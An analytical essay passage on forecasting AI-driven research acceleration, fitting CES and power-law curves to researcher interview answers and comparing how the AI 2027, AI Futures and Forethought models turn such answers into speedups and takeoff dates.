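A power law never levels off, so anyone who believes in a labor limit needs the CES function. With equal weights on labor and compute and 164 times the labor, it becomes

software speedup = (0.5 + 0.5 × 164^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is −0.4, the value Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing, 164^ρ is 0.13. The sum in parentheses is then 0.565, and raising it to the power of −2.5 gives a speedup of 4.2. With unlimited labor, only the first 0.5 in the parentheses would remain, so the speedup has a limit of 5.7. If ρ is −0.155, close to zero and typical of the values forecasters choose, the speedup is 7.8 and the limit is 88.

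These two speedups are much closer together than the limits. They correspond to answers of 2.6 and 4.4 when converted back to overall progress. An answer that ten years' worth of progress would take 3.9 years implies a limit of about 6, and an answer of 2.3 years implies a limit of about 88. Someone who answers in whole years might round these to 4 and 2.

Working in the other direction, the next table finds the ρ that matches each answer. The speedups include the correction for compute.

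| Answer | Software speedup | Fitted ρ | Labor limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1, 3 years' worth | 2 | −0.99 | 2.0 |
| Researcher 5, 3 years' worth | 5 | −0.32 | 8.8 |
| Researcher 2, 5 years' worth | 5.7 | −0.27 | 13 |
| Average of all five researchers | 9 | −0.11 | 540 |
| Researcher 4, 3 years' worth | 19 | 0.12 | none |
| Researcher 3, 60 years' worth | 39 | 0.39 | none |

With equal weights, a ρ of zero gives a speedup of 12.8, so any higher answer requires labor and compute to be good substitutes. Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, mostly for other industries. The five researchers' answers imply values of ρ that cover most of that range and extend well above it, so they don't help much in choosing among the economists' estimates.

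The labor limit is also extremely sensitive to the compute correction. The average overall speedup of 5 corresponds to a limit of 8.8 without the correction, about 36 if compute supplies a third of progress, and about 540 if it supplies half. With the 56 percent share from *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, the limit is roughly 12,000. All four limits assume the same answer from the respondents, and nobody knows compute's share of progress precisely enough to say which is right.

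The speedup also depends on where the parallel penalty enters the formula. Whitfill and Wu assume that λ applies to research output as a whole. With a ρ of −0.4 and a λ of 0.5, 900 times the labor then gives a speedup of 2.2 instead of 4.2, and the limit falls from 5.7 to 2.4. A forecaster who takes ρ from one model and λ from another needs to check that both use λ the same way.

A single curve may not describe a company that reorganizes around abundant labor. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) acknowledges that its model leaves out a shift toward research that needs less compute. Such a shift would move the company to a different curve with a higher limit. The interviewees may have allowed for it, since the interviewer asked them how abundant labor might get around each bottleneck. If they did, the fitted ρ reflects a mixture of today's research and the research they imagined.

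### Two curves through the same answer

Suppose a respondent's answer, after the corrections, is that 164 times the labor would speed up software progress by a factor of 4.2. The CES function with a ρ of −0.4 and a power law with an elasticity of 0.28 fit this answer equally well. The table shows the pace of software progress that each curve predicts, with today's pace as 1.

| Labor compared with today | Power law, ε = 0.28 | CES function, ρ = −0.4 |
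|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One half | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 10 times | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 164 times | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 times | 13 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 times | 48 | 5.6 |

The curves agree only at today's labor and at 164 times as much. At a million times the labor, the power law predicts a speedup of 48, while the CES curve stays below its limit of 5.7. Forecasters who study automated research are interested in increases of this size. The respondent's answer does not favor either prediction, and a more precise answer would not either, because both curves would still pass through it.

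The curves separate because their slopes differ. The power law has an elasticity of 0.28 everywhere, while the CES curve's elasticity falls from 0.5 at today's labor to about 0.12 at 164 times as much. The CES curve's average elasticity over that range is also 0.28, and the answer measures only this average.

Changing labor's weight changes both ρ and the limit. If labor has a weight of 0.7, the same speedup of 4.2 requires a ρ of about −0.82 and implies a limit of 4.3, which the copies would already have nearly reached. If labor has a weight of 0.4, ρ is about −0.22 and the limit is 10. Forethought points out that economists use the CES function for its convenient mathematical properties and that there is little evidence for its exact shape, so the true curve may not be a CES function.

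Asking the same respondent about even more labor would distinguish the power law from the CES curve. If labor increased another tenfold, the power law predicts that the pace of progress would nearly double, from 4.2 to 7.9 times today's, while the CES curve predicts that it would rise by only a fifth, to 5.0. But a company with 9,000 times today's labor is even harder to imagine than one with 900 times, and a respondent who ignored the numbers and gave the same answer to both questions would appear to believe that the pace has a ceiling.

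Questions about less labor are easier to relate to experience. With half the labor, the power law predicts an 18 percent loss of progress and the CES curve a 31 percent loss. The median answer in the 2022 AI Impacts survey was 25 percent, about halfway between them, but it comes from different people and a question that didn't specify compute. The predictions differ more with a tenth of the labor, when progress would be 1.9 times slower under the power law and 4.1 times slower under the CES curve.

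*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* poses a more extreme version of the question. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time and a fifth of its workforce. With a λ of 0.5, this is about 112 times less labor. The power law would make SlowCorp 3.7 times slower, and the CES curve would make it 28 times slower. Greenblatt and Lifland guessed that it would be at least ten times slower. Their guess partly reflects SlowCorp's lack of above-average researchers. Still, a respondent who gave both that answer and a speedup of 4.2 from the copies would probably not believe in a power law.

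A full CES curve with a parallel penalty has three unknown numbers, so it takes at least three suitable answers from the same person. An answer about a small change in the speed of work gives the weight on labor, which in the CES function is the labor elasticity at today's level. An answer about a much larger change in speed then gives ρ, and an answer about how many additional researchers would be worth the same as a given gain in speed gives λ. Three answers will always produce some curve, even if the respondent was guessing, so checking whether the respondent's beliefs follow a CES curve takes a fourth answer, such as the pace of research with a tenth of today's labor.

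## How forecasting models use the answers

For the best-known models, forecasters took single answers from small groups of researchers, adjusted them and filled the gaps with their own guesses. They did not have several matching answers from the same person. The researchers' answers affect some models' forecasts more than others.

### The multipliers in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast of April 2025 starts when AI can do all the coding in AI research and ends with superintelligence. For each step in between, they estimate how long human researchers alone would need on a fixed supply of chips. They then divide that time by a progress multiplier, which is how much AI systems speed up software progress when compute barely grows.

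The forecast begins with the superhuman coder. A company with this system can use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 agents for every human researcher, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. These numbers match those in Forethought's interviews, but in the forecast people still choose the experiments and interpret the results.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make AI research 5 times as fast, but cite no survey or interview for this number. They guess that coding would go about 100 times as fast, and then estimate how this would affect the pace of research. Moving chips to the most urgent project whenever it can use them would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments and less waste would each contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Blind spots shared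 by identical agents could slow research by up to a fifth. The combined estimate is 5.8, which they lower to 5 and call "just a guess."

The forecast starts using polls and interviews when it estimates the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher, a system that does all research work as well as the best human, again with 30 times the workers at 30 times the speed. Extending the list of gains to this system gave a multiplier of 417, which the authors thought was too high. They chose 25 instead because two other calculations gave results close to that.

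One of these calculations starts from a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, who estimated how fast their research would go with a tenth of their compute. The median was 60 percent of the usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent because frontier research depends more on compute, and then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute. People who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own working time, so the multiplier on their research pace is 30 times the fraction of the usual pace they could keep with that much compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland put that fraction at 22 percent, for a multiplier of about 7, but the formula in their footnote gives 26 percent, for a multiplier of nearly 8. Using the poll's median of 60 percent instead of 40 percent would have given a multiplier of 14.

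| Step in the calculation | Multiplier | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | Poll of six researchers, lowered by the authors |
| 30 times as many workers | 3 | Authors' guess |
| Everyone is as good as the best | 2.5 | Survey of eight researchers, lowered by the authors |
| Workers are less diverse | about 0.5 | Authors' guess |
| All steps together | 26 | |

In his essay on compute bottlenecks, Davidson cites the survey in the third row. The survey's eight respondents, all friends of its authors, worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The authors took the square root of the median answer, which reduced it from a factor of 6.25 to 2.5, because companies already employ some of their best people.

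The other calculation uses Forethought's five interviews. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average speedup of 5, because about half of all progress comes from compute, and multiplied by the same 2.5 for quality. They report a result of 24.

The agreement between the two calculations, which surprised the authors, is weaker evidence than it seems, because both include the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. For the scenario in the interviews, where the copies are no better and no less diverse than the current staff, the Slack calculation gives 21 and the interviews give 10. The final results match only because the authors reduced the Slack figure to account for lost diversity but did not reduce the interview figure. With the same reduction, the interviews would have given about 13.

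### How the multipliers affect the AI 2027 dates

Suppose people alone would need T years for a step, and the multiplier rises exponentially from m₁ to m₂ along the way. The step then takes

time = T × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

Kokotajlo and Lifland's next milestone is an AI researcher vastly better than any human, with a multiplier of 250. They estimate that people alone would need 19 years to get from the superhuman AI researcher to this milestone. The formula gives 0.3 years, the same as the median of their simulation. They give superintelligence a multiplier of 2,000. By this formula, the whole path from the superhuman coder to superintelligence takes about ten months.

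We can repeat the calculation with the most extreme interview answers instead of the average, keeping the later multipliers in proportion. Researcher 1's estimate of a 1.5x speedup lowers the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher to 7.5, and the path takes 2.2 years. Researcher 3's estimate of a 20x speedup raises it to 100, and the path takes four to five months. The interview answers therefore matter to anyone preparing for a takeoff, but one that takes about two years is still very fast.

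The estimates of how long people alone would need matter much more. The authors' 80 percent interval for the step with a median of 0.3 years runs from two weeks to 56 years. They did not model uncertainty about the multipliers, so this range comes from the human-only time. The 19 years follow from a guess that people would need five years to get from an AI as good as the company's median researcher to one as good as its best. A guess of ten years would give 60 years instead of 19. The authors consulted three professional forecasters, who expected the step to take about a year.

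The forecast also had limited influence on the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that it informed the spacing of the milestones but was mainly a way to explain the authors' reasoning, partly because changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work.

### Coding labor and compute in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a model that includes experiment compute explicitly. The model uses a CES function to combine coding labor L and experiment compute C into experiment throughput X:

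X = (α(C^0.65)^ρ + (1−α)(L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

The exponent of 0.5 is the parallel penalty. With the exponent of 0.65, ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. A ρ of −0.155 gives a σ of about 0.87, so labor and compute are mild complements. Total research effort is throughput multiplied by research taste.

These values come from judgments about hypothetical cases, such as research with unlimited coding labor or with ten times more or less compute, not from measurements at a company. The modelers are extremely unsure how fast research would go with unlimited coding labor, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 201 times the usual pace. The geometric midpoint of that interval is 20. If 20 is the labor limit, α is 0.63, and research with a tenth of the compute would go at 37 percent of its usual pace. That is close to the 40 percent in the older *AI 2027* forecast, so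 the two models treat compute similarly.

With the same α, Forethought's 30 copies at 30 times the speed would multiply throughput by 4.3 if taste stayed the same. A labor limit of 2 would reduce the multiplier to 1.4, and a limit of 201 would raise it to about 11. The exponent on compute has no direct effect because C does not change.

At median settings, the older timelines model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one forecasts it in December 2031. Adding experiment compute as an input accounts for about one year of this five-year delay. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for another year, and changes to various parameters account for one more. The other two years come from the new model's smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that milestone. The older model had assumed that further gains in software efficiency were no harder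 to achieve than earlier ones, and a bug had exaggerated how much early AI systems helped.

A one-year change is not large compared with other revisions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), one parameter of the AI Futures Model could move the date from 2028 to 2049. This parameter determines whether each doubling of METR's time horizon is easier than the last, and is unrelated to labor or compute.

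In August 2026, partly because of this problem, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to date the milestone, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift. In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo assumes that AI now doubles coders' speed (an uplift of 2), that the amount of uplift above 1 doubles every five months, and that an uplift of 20 marks the Automated Coder. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. If today's uplift were only 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound, it would take 44 months. Self-reports from Anthropic's staff are part of the evidence for both the current uplift and its growth, so answers to questions about AI tools now affect this date more than answers to questions about fixed compute.

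In the full model, coding uplift at the Automated Coder is 32. If this means 32 times as much parallel labor, it is equivalent to a 5.7-fold gain in speed, which raises throughput by a factor of 1.8 when the labor limit is 20. The model can therefore predict that AI will take over all coding within a few years without predicting that this alone will speed up research very much.

### Research taste and harder ideas

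Once AI systems have automated coding, better taste contributes most of the further acceleration in the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project describes a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of the speedup faster than the last, with no additional compute or coding labor. The ratio of one doubling time to the previous one is

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and m is the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With Lifland's median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, b is about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of the simulations.

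Neither ρ nor the labor limit appears in this formula, because throughput is constant when labor and compute are fixed, and taste multiplies it. Raising the labor limit from 20 to 200 would make the start faster but would not change whether taste alone can sustain an acceleration.

The value of m depends on how much taste varies among people and how quickly AI systems move through that range. In the December version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile learned 3.7 times as much from experiments as the median researcher. Considering taste alone, respondents to the *AI 2027* survey had given a similar figure, a 3.25-fold difference between a company of the best researchers and a company of median ones. The modelers also have a survey with 12 responses, which suggests that each standard deviation of ability adds about as much taste near the top of the human range as it does lower down. They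 advise treating this result with great caution, and it provides no evidence about AI systems far above that range.

The modelers estimated how fast AI systems improve from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project also used a forthcoming test of research taste by P-Zero Research. Lifland raised his estimates of the rate of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3 and of a top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4 times the median. If m rises in proportion and nothing else changes, b falls to about 1.07. With Kokotajlo's rate of 3 and the same 4 for top researchers, b is about 0.89, so each doubling would be faster than the last. The two forecasters can agree about labor and compute and still disagree on whether taste alone can sustain an acceleration.

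The August version also accounts for the time companies need to train a new model before they benefit from better software. This slowed the forecast takeoff somewhat, regardless of the values used for labor and taste.

### Forethought's initial speedup

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) instead start from AI systems that can automate all AI research. The initial speedup in software progress, as soon as a company uses these systems, is a direct input to their model, with a range of 2x to 32x and a median of 8x.

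The range is a judgment based partly on Forethought's interviews. Its median is close to the software speedup of about 9 that the average interview answer implies. Forethought also considers the argument in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which supports higher values. The range does not refer to a particular increase in labor, so it covers uncertainty about both how many AI researchers a company could run and what they could achieve.

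After the start, progress depends on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At fixed compute, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson's estimate of r fell from 2 in 2022 to 1.2 in 2025, while theirs was about 4. They think he gives too little weight to capabilities that older methods could not have reached with any amount of compute.

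The next table shows how long it would take to make ten years' worth of software progress, where a normal year of progress makes software three times as efficient. The calculation keeps r constant and leaves out training time and the physical limits of software.

| r | Initial speedup of 2 | Initial speedup of 8 | Initial speedup of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 years | 6 years | 18 months |
| 1.2 | 2.4 years | 7 months | 2 months |
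| 2 | 13 months | 3 months | 3–4 weeks |

The initial speedup matters much more here than the labor limit does for a taste-only singularity. With an r of 1.2, the initial speedup determines whether ten years' worth of progress fits into one year. But a high initial speedup can't make up for a low r indefinitely. With an r of 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last, so a company that starts at twice the normal pace eventually falls behind the normal pace.

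The AI Futures Project objects that Davidson and Houlden convert every gain into a number of parallel workers, which it considers a less natural unit than research taste. The choice of unit affects which answers a forecaster needs. In Forethought's model, a forecaster could directly replace the range of 2 to 32 with a better estimate of the speedup from automated researchers. In the AI Futures Model, the forecaster would first have to split that estimate between the effects of more labor and better taste.

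### The same labor in each forecast

The table compares the forecasts for 30 times the workers at 30 times the speed, or for the closest case each forecast covers. All the speedups are for software progress. The AI Futures Model speedups are calculations that assume a labor limit of 20.

| Forecast | Kind of labor | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's interviews, average | Copies of the current staff | 9 |
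| AI 2027, superhuman coder | Coding only | 5 |
| AI 2027, superhuman AI researcher | All research, at the level of the best | 25 |
| AI Futures Model, today's taste | Coding only | 4 |
| AI Futures Model, best researchers' taste | All research, at the level of the best | 15 |
| Forethought's explosion model | All research, amount unspecified | 8 (2–32) |

The forecasts' speedup estimates differ less than their dates suggest. For coding alone, the AI Futures Model gives almost the same speedup as *AI 2027*. Its figure for superhuman researchers is lower, but well inside the interval of 5 to 112 that *AI 2027* calculated from the interviews. The new model still has a longer median time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project attributes mainly to slower improvement in taste.

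None of the models represents the interview scenario exactly, because several of the five researchers expected the copies to use their extra time to design and choose experiments better. In the AI Futures Model, more labor only gets experiments coded and running sooner, and only better taste improves the choice of experiments. This could explain why the average interview answer is about twice the model's speedup for today's taste. To represent the view that a mediocre researcher with a month to plan an experiment can match an excellent one with a day, a model would have to let labor improve taste.
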